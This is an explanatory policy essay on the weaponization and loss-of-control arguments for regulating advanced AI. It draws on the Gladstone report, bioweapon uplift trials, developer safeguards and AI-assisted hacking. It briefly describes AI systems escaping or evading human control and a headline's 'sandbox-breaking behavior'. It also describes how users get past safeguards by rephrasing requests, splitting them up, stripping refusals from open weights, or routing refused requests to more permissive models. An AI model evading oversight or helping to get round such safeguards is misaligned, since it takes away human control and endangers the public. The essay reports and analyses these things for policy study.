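# Weaponization and control as public-safety arguments for regulating smarter-than-human AI

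## The two arguments and where they came from

Laws and bills on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ a good deal in what they require of companies, but the public-safety case for them rests mostly on two arguments. The first is that people who want to do great harm might get the means from an AI system. The second is that humans might lose control of AI systems.

The weaponization argument starts from the premise that few people have the knowledge and skill to make a weapon of mass destruction, and that most of those who would like to kill on that scale have neither. An AI system with a specialist's knowledge, open to anyone with an account, could provide some of what they lack. Proponents conclude that governments should make developers check whether their models give this kind of help and block it before release.

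The control argument is about the systems that the leading companies are trying to build, which would outperform people at most important work, including planning, persuasion and writing software. Developers have no dependable way to make such a system pursue the aims they intended. If its aims differed from theirs and it was better than they were at getting results, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. On this view, governments have to act before anyone builds such a system because they may not get a second chance.

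In the weapons argument, a person intends the harm and AI supplies the means, whereas loss of control can cause harm even if the developer is conscientious and every user obeys the law. Loss of control also requires a wider range of abilities. A model that is expert in virology but bad at running a business could still help someone with a pathogen, while a system would have to be good at many things to escape its operators. A model may therefore be dangerous as a weapons adviser well before any model can escape control. Hacking skill matters to both arguments because it would help a human attacker and would also help a system evade shutdown.

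### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task. The models that qualify change over time, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which was at the frontier in early 2024, has long since fallen behind. Lawmakers want a fixed criterion, and they often use training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called its weights, until the outputs improve, and engineers count the work in floating-point operations. A common legal cut-off, or compute threshold, is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while a data center running 100,000 such chips at full speed would take under twelve days. Few companies can afford that. *International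 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough guide to danger and is becoming less reliable. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. Bengio and colleagues also found that improvements in 2025 came increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer while they answer. A count of training operations leaves out the computation used to answer.

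A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers or publish them for download as "open weights". Once it has published them, it cannot take them back, and anyone can run the model unobserved. The developer also loses most of its control over the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers and checking who has an account. Even on a company's own servers these measures sometimes fail, because users can get a forbidden answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. A user who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

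How much a model's help matters depends on what the person could have done without it. Uplift is how much using an AI system increases someone's chance of completing a harmful task. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds beyond what people could already do with books, the internet and other tools. For example, a model that recites a textbook on toxins may look alarming but add almost no marginal risk.

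Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. "Goal" describes behavior and does not imply consciousness. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and its behavior during training could not have revealed the difference. Loss of control is far more serious. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a misaligned system can be harmless, as the coin agent was.

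Much policy rests on the idea of human-level AI, but definitions of it vary. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that can outperform humans in all economic and strategically relevant domains. TIME's article about their work, *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, describes AGI as performing *most* tasks at or above human level. The gap between "all" and "most" is wide because an AI system can excel at hard problems while failing at easy ones. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported a discussion in which participants wanted to stop using benchmark scores and instead ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or shift a military balance. "Smarter-than-human AI" is a workable middle term for systems that outperform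 people across most economically and strategically important tasks. The control argument is strongest for superintelligence, which lies far beyond that level, while the weaponization argument doesn't depend on AI reaching either level.

### From Turing to the State Department

The worry about control dates from the early years of computing. In May 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", in which he said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled. He thought the danger, if it came, would probably come within a thousand years. In another talk that year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by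 talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, referring to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

Scholars still disagree about how much Turing was joking in the passage. Either way, he gave a reason to think that machines would become more able than people, but no reason to think that their aims would conflict with human ones, which is the other half of the modern control argument. Bengio and colleagues name two other founders of the field, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, among those who raised the concern early.

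For decades this was a matter for specialists. It reached a much wider public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders from Meta had not signed. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the center kept the statement brief so that experts, who found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, could do so and see who else agreed.

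The sentence does not specify how extinction might happen, so people who feared an engineered plague and people who feared a runaway machine could both sign it. That helped it gather hundreds of signatures from more than two dozen countries, but it also limits what the sentence can prove. It is good evidence that people with deep knowledge of AI, some with a commercial interest in the technology, took the worst outcomes seriously in 2023, but it gives no probability and proposes no law.

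The report that Harris, Harris and Beall wrote for the US State Department presents the two dangers together, as "weaponization" and "loss of control". Their four-person company, Gladstone AI, earned its money by briefing officials. TIME reported that officials at the early briefings often agreed the risks were significant but said another department was responsible. In late 2021 the company found an interested client in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams handle risks from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The bureau invited bids in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, for a study to help it decide whether AI belonged on its watch list. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered 247 pages on February 26, 2024. The client probably shaped the result, because a nonproliferation office's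 work is to determine who might get hold of a dangerous thing and how to keep it from spreading, and much of the report covers those questions.

Over thirteen months, Harris and colleagues spoke to more than two hundred people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview published after the report's release, Jeremie Harris said that they had also sought out skeptics and asked government weapons experts to attack the analysis. But they chose whom to consult, and the figure of two hundred doesn't measure how many people agreed with them. Although the State Department commissioned the report, its first page states that the views in it do not reflect those of the department or the US government. The department did not answer TIME's requests for comment.

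Their weaponization category covers the use of advanced AI to design "and even execute" catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, as well as new weapons such as robot swarms. VentureBeat, which covered the full report, also listed disinformation campaigns under this heading, which makes the category much broader than "mass destruction" suggests. They define loss of control as a failure of alignment in which a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They thought that systems built with current techniques might prove uncontrollable and "could behave adversarially to human beings by default". They say the spread of AI capabilities makes both dangers worse, as does the race among companies, which rewards speed and gives little immediate return on safety.

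The remedies were sweeping. Harris and colleagues arranged them in five "lines of effort":

- interim safeguards, including an observatory to track advanced AI and export controls on its supply chain;
- training, warning systems and contingency plans inside the government;
- public money for safety research and standards;
- a new federal agency with power to license AI development, together with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers;
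- an international agency to verify compliance, and a regime among allies to control the supply chain.

Under the licensing scheme, Congress would ban training models above a certain amount of compute, and companies would need permission above a lower threshold. Officials would also "urgently" consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail for offenders. Edouard Harris told TIME that the authors had looked hard for ways to avoid a publication ban, but that releasing a model is irreversible: "all you can do is just take the damage."

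Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold. The press emphasized a threshold just above GPT-4, but a comment evidently from the authors, posted under Mowshowitz's (2024) long review, *On the Gladstone Report*, objected that every number in the report was an illustration of how a regulator might calculate a limit. Mowshowitz judged that the report would not persuade an informed skeptic, because it contained more assertion than argument. His judgment carries some weight because he mostly agreed with the authors about the danger. The report did more to organize the debate than to settle it, and later bills use the same two categories.

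### Other ways of dividing the field

Harris and colleagues divide the risks into weaponization and loss of control, but other writers divide them differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk also uses two categories, "misuse risks" that come from human decisions and "accident risks" such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. The Center for AI Safety divides catastrophic risks into four groups: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs correspond roughly to weaponization and loss of control. The race and the organizational failures are closer to causes than to outcomes, since a company that hurries or tolerates sloppy procedures makes both kinds of disaster more likely. Harris and colleagues also treat competition as a factor that increases both risks, so part of the disagreement is about how to classify the risks.

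Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Each of the two public-safety arguments covers a small part of one category. Malicious use includes fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well as weapons. Malfunctions include invented facts and faulty code as well as loss of control. Systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society, include lost jobs and the erosion of people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

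Some cases don't fit neatly into either argument. A person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that machines ought to be free of it, which would combine misuse with loss of control. People could also lose control even if nobody meant any harm and every system did as it was told. Competition could push companies and governments to hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible local reason. Mowshowitz faulted the Gladstone report for missing this possibility. Bengio and colleagues call a related outcome "passive" loss of control, in which society relies so heavily on AI that human control declines, and distinguish it from the "active" kind, in which systems work to evade oversight. The control argument that lawmakers usually hear is about the active kind.

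Both arguments leave out much else, including AI's effect on jobs and biased systems that turn down loan or job applications. Even the broader surveys have narrowed. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. For a public-safety case, the omission of states matters more. The weaponization argument usually concerns terrorists, criminals or foreign thieves, rather than governments that use AI to watch their own citizens or choose targets in a war. Such a government acts on its own authority, and a licensing agency that answers to it is poorly placed to stop it.

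## How AI could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon

The weaponization argument is mostly about biology and, to a lesser extent, chemistry. It runs through five premises:

1. Some people want to kill on a mass scale.
2. Lack of skill stops most of them, more than lack of will or materials.
3. AI systems can supply much of the missing skill.
4. Safeguards on those systems, and the other barriers in an attacker's way, fail often enough to matter.
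5. Defenses such as screening, detection and vaccines do not improve fast enough to make up the difference.

Proponents conclude that advanced AI makes mass-casualty attacks more likely. That conclusion depends on all five premises, each of which is a matter of degree. Few people deny that skill is a barrier or that a chatbot can supply some of it, and most of the disagreement is about how much.

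### Who would attack, and what stops them

Successful biological attacks are very rare, and the simplest explanation is that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. People with the motive also rarely have the biological expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will remove this protection by making intelligence available to people who are malicious but otherwise average. He suspects there are many of them. Nobody has a reliable count of such people, and few cases are known.

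The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make both kinds of weapon in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths, and the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. The cult's chemists got further with sarin, a nerve agent. On March 20, 1995, five members released it on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800. The sarin was impure, and a better batch could have killed many more.

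Aum's failures show that will, money and time are not enough. Whether a chatbot would have made up the difference is less clear. The head of the cult's biological work had been a graduate student in virology, so the group had textbook knowledge. Perhaps it lacked the right specialist, in which case an AI adviser might have caught the mistake with the anthrax. Or perhaps it lacked laboratory experience, patience and good management, which a chatbot is less able to provide. The first explanation fits the anthrax better, and the second fits the sarin, which the cult made in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

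In 2001, an attacker with both skill and intent killed five people in the United States by mailing letters containing anthrax. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. Seth Donoughe, a researcher at the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that people have tried to make biological weapons a fair number of times, and that lack of expertise was one of the major reasons they failed.

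Nuclear weapons are different because materials are the main barrier. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only states have built the industrial plants that produce them, and inspectors and intelligence agencies watch for new ones. An AI adviser cannot replace an enrichment plant, although it might help a government that already has one. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, takes less skill than the others. An attacker would still have to obtain a strong radioactive source, and the weapon would probably cause contamination and panic more than mass death.

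Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. Aum's experience shows that skill matters, but a poison, unlike a pathogen, does not reproduce, so an attacker who wants mass casualties has to make a lot of it from ingredients that governments control. Equipment is also less of an obstacle in biology, where basic laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars online, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. For these reasons, most research on AI and weapons concerns viruses and bacteria.

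### What models know and what novices can do with them

Models now do very well on written tests of practical biology. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, designed so that a web search would not answer them. In the first results, which TIME reported in 2025, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times reported that by early 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

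Researchers run uplift trials, in which some participants can use AI and others have only the internet, because a model's test score does not show what a person could do with its help. The early trials were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and two 2025 laboratory trials with eight and ten participants.

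Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, worked only with it or only without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

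The other study took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

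On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group usually did somewhat better on the individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

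The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and separated the tasks, which made the problem easier than a real one, so even the few who finished did not show that they could complete a whole project alone.

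Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials of novices may miss the people whom AI helps most.

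### The tacit-knowledge objection

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and by watching others, and cannot fully write it down. Examples include recognizing healthy cells and working out why an experiment has failed. A chatbot trained on every textbook may be unable to teach these skills. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

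Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has to complete a series of difficult steps. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all seven is under 1%. AI helps most with research and planning, while most of the remaining steps are physical. On this view, improving a few steps barely raises the attacker's overall chance of success, and only teams with long experience and institutional support are likely to finish.

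The Active Site trial gives this objection some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. But other results count against the objection. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit skills such as sterile technique, yet most novices managed it even without AI. The AI group had much more trouble with a task that required them to choose the right pieces of DNA, where the models often gave wrong answers. SecureBio and RAND, an American research organization, later analyzed the participants' chats. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for forecasting because developers can correct wrong advice in the next model more easily than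 they can improve a user's manual skills.

By Olvera's arithmetic, a small improvement at every step could also help an attacker more than a large improvement at one. If AI made one of the seven steps certain, the overall chance of success would only double, to 1.6%. If it instead raised the chance at every step from 50% to 70%, the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the overall chance would rise more than tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. Gains probably do not multiply this neatly in practice, because people who pass one step would often have passed the next anyway. Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.32-fold improvement for the three core tasks as a sequence, and their interval again included no improvement. Still, a modest gain could be dangerous if it extended to every step.

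An attacker might have some training, recruit someone trained, or pay others to do parts of the work. The tacit-knowledge objection is strongest when the attacker is an untrained person working alone with a chatbot, and weaker when the attacker is a small group with money and a biology graduate.

### Marginal risk

Another objection is that AI adds little risk because it gives attackers little they did not already have. Scientific papers, protocols and textbooks are online, and someone who cannot use them is unlikely to do better with a summary. On this view, a frightening transcript of a model's answers does not by itself prove that AI has added to the danger, and a law that restricts the model but leaves the same information public will do little good.

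In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that the chatbots had given them detailed advice on obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one had included steps he hadn't thought to ask about. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The experts' accounts are weak evidence that chatbots would help novices, because the testers already knew what to ask and could recognize a good answer.

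Proponents reply that having information somewhere on the internet is different from having it assembled in answer to a question. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the difference is stark, and that someone trying to find the pieces themselves would probably fail. The uplift trials tested this, since their control groups had the internet. Zhang and colleagues found that AI had a large advantage over ordinary searching on computer-based problems, while the Active Site trial found at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. The marginal-risk objection therefore fails for planning and analysis, but it held up fairly well for laboratory work with the models of mid-2025.

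Researchers also have to decide what to compare a model with. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial that gave novices five hours to plan the recreation of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Outside experts helped design the marking scheme, and the trial involved no laboratory work. This design suits a company deciding whether one more release would add to the existing danger, but it has a weakness as a basis for policy. If each developer compares its model with its rivals' latest, each can truthfully report a small added risk while the total keeps growing. Ten releases that each improve an attacker's chances by 10% would together multiply them by about 2.6. Developers can avoid this problem by assessing the total risk as well as the addition, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic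 Risk Report* (2026) credits Anthropic with doing both in August 2026.

### What developers found in their own models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological risks because they could no longer rule out that a novice could make a weapon with their models, though neither had shown that one could. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under stricter biological safeguards than it had used before. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that in Anthropic's own trial of planning for weapons acquisition, participants with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it. Zhang and colleagues report that such results contributed to the company's decision. OpenAI told TIME in April that it had added new protections against biological risks to its latest models, and in July it classified its ChatGPT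 agent, as a precaution, as having "High" capability in biology. Bengio and colleagues gave the same reason for the 2025 safeguards, and considered it hard to judge how much material barriers still hold attackers back.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds, set out in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. It reaches "CB-2" if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its best models as having reached CB-1, although it says it cannot be sure, and judges that they fall short of CB-2.

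The tests behind this judgment gave mixed results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the company's two long virology exercises, above its threshold of 0.80. Biology experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The testers found guesses presented as figures, errors of scale and few new ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, but others carried them forward, so novices are the most likely to be misled.

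Anthropic has been blunter about what its models could do without safeguards. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that an unsafeguarded version could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the version on general release could give a malicious actor capabilities they could find nowhere else. This is a direct claim of marginal risk from a company that would profit from selling the model without restrictions. But a reputation for building powerful models is also good for business, and the public cannot check most of the tests.

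It is also unclear what result would make Anthropic declare that a model had crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on its November model but complained that the company hadn't specified such a result. In one exercise with that model, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

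Besides general-purpose chatbots, the concern extends to the specialized biological design tools that scientists use, which train on genetic or structural data instead of ordinary text. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that such models had helped to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These tools can be relatively small, so a compute threshold for frontier models could miss them. They also take more expertise to use, so they are more relevant to a skilled team than to a novice.

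### Safeguards and other defenses

Anthropic's main biological safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and passes risky requests to a less capable model. It has trouble telling good research from bad because the two can involve the same work, so making it stricter also turns away more legitimate scientists. Vaccine researchers, for example, sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones. In August 2026 it reported an update that cut these diversions by about 85%. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor but still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*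 (2026).

Safeguards on AI models sometimes fail to block dangerous information. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Safeguards can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. This is evidence of how hard it is to apply a safeguard everywhere, not of any attack. Safeguards on open-weight models are weaker still, since users can remove them.

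Companies have also caught people doing worrying work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five biological cases among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes them in some detail. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on dangerous bird flu. Filters kept the researcher from using the strongest models, and Anthropic judged that the help had been limited. One developer's refusals do much less to prevent misuse if a competitor's model will answer. In another case, the people behind a grant application with links to a military research institute had reached Claude through an intermediary service that sent refused requests to other companies' more permissive models.

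It was not clear in any of the five cases that anyone intended to build a weapon, and all the research could have had legitimate uses. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* mentions a more explicit request, reported by Google, in which a user asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponized biological agents. Such cases confirm that some people make these requests, but we can't tell from them how many others went undetected, or whether any of them could have carried out the instructions. Several of the people Anthropic caught also look more like professional scientists than the untrained loners usually imagined.

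Barriers outside the AI companies also matter. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and the United States recently introduced rules on ordering it. AI could weaken this barrier by helping people disguise what they are buying. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for that ability, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and the company doubts that the test shows much about whether the designs would work. Britain has created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines. SFist notes that the Trump administration, meanwhile, has scaled back some oversight and biodefense funding.

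AI helps defenders too, and they have far more scientists and money than any terrorist group. But they have to develop a treatment, test it and distribute it to millions of people while the disease is spreading. The least tested premise in the argument is that defenses will not keep pace, and uplift trials cannot show whether it is true.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people a year would like to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, that 1% of them try, and that 0.1% of attempts succeed. That makes ten attempts a year and, on average, one successful attack a century. If AI raises the chance of success to 1%, the same ten attempts a year lead to an average of one successful attack a decade.

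Now suppose safeguards block 90% of the added chance of success from AI, reducing it from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09. Each attempt then has a 0.19% chance of success, and the average gap between successful attacks is about 53 years. The table varies the assumptions about AI and safeguards but keeps the attempts at ten a year.

| Assumption | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average gap between successes |
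|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 100 years |
| AI raises success to 1%, no safeguards | 1% | 10 years |
| Same, safeguards block 50% of the added chance | 0.55% | 18 years |
| Same, safeguards block 90% | 0.19% | 53 years |
| Same, safeguards block 99% | 0.109% | 92 years |
| AI raises success only 1.4-fold, no safeguards | 0.14% | 71 years |
| AI raises success to 10%, no safeguards | 10% | 1 year |

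These are averages, and attacks would not come at regular intervals. If attacks happened independently, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 10% without AI, 63% with unprotected AI and 17% with safeguards that block 90%. Expected deaths per year are the average number of attacks per year multiplied by the average death toll. If that toll were 10,000, expected deaths would be 100, 1,000 and 190 a year, respectively. Better vaccines or faster detection would lower the toll, and a more contagious pathogen would raise it.

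Doubling the number of would-be attackers, the share who try or the chance that an attempt succeeds doubles the risk. But if AI raises only the chance of success, the other two don't affect how many times greater the risk becomes. It rises tenfold whether there are 100 would-be attackers or 100,000. The increase would be larger if AI also led more people to try. If 5% did so instead of 1%, every gap in the table except the one without AI would shrink to a fifth of its length.

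The estimate of what AI adds therefore depends most on how much it raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the table, changing that assumption moves the average gap from 71 years to one year. The best public evidence on this assumption is the Active Site trial, in which only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. The models used in the trial are now more than a year old.

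## Whether cyberattacks belong in the weapons argument

Researchers have far more evidence about AI and hacking than about AI and biological weapons, partly because criminals and governments attack computers every day. Researchers can also test a model's hacking ability directly and harmlessly by giving it a copy of a flawed program and seeing whether it breaks in. It is harder to judge what the results mean for public safety, because a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the people who would fix it.

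It is also debatable whether hacking belongs with weapons of mass destruction. A 1948 United Nations definition covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. No cyberattack has come close to that level of destruction. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, but it caused no known mass deaths. An attack that shut down electricity, water or hospitals for weeks could kill many people. Even then, engineers could start restoring service at once, whereas a pathogen keeps spreading by itself.

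Hacking fits the premises of the weapons argument rather well, except that the step from a successful attack to mass death is weak. Many people already want to attack computers, ransomware gangs make a living from it, and attackers don't need rare materials. The step to mass death matters less if a law also counts very large property damage as a catastrophe. Some lawmakers have written "cyber weapon" into legislation. The step matters even less to those who argue from national security, as the think tank IAPS does in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026).

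### From a flaw to mass harm

A cyberattack often starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend. The most valuable kind is a zero-day, which the makers don't know about and have had no time to fix. The attacker also needs an exploit, a way to use the mistake to crash the machine, steal data or take control. One machine is seldom the goal, so the attacker then has to move through the network to something more important without anyone noticing. To cause mass harm, the attacker would have to stop a service that people depend on to stay alive, in many places or for a long time, and keep engineers from restoring it.

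AI speeds up these steps unevenly. Models were already good at finding flaws before 2026, and the clearest recent gain is in writing exploits. The best evidence on moving through a network comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks and asks models to carry out a whole chain of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on these simulations. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete both of the institute's networks from start to finish. But the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. There is hardly any public evidence that AI helps with the last step, turning control of a network into mass casualties.

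Criminals have started to use AI for the earlier steps. In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had written code to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems, and planned to use it on a large scale. The code contained signs of AI authorship, including an invented severity score. The group's mistakes probably interfered with the attack, and Google told the tool's makers, who fixed the flaw.

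### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not put it on sale. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

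Some security experts doubted that the model was unusually capable. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* mentions that the security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. If older models could do much the same, withholding this one would not protect anyone.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws and finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics who thought the two models were equal had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one the partners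 received.

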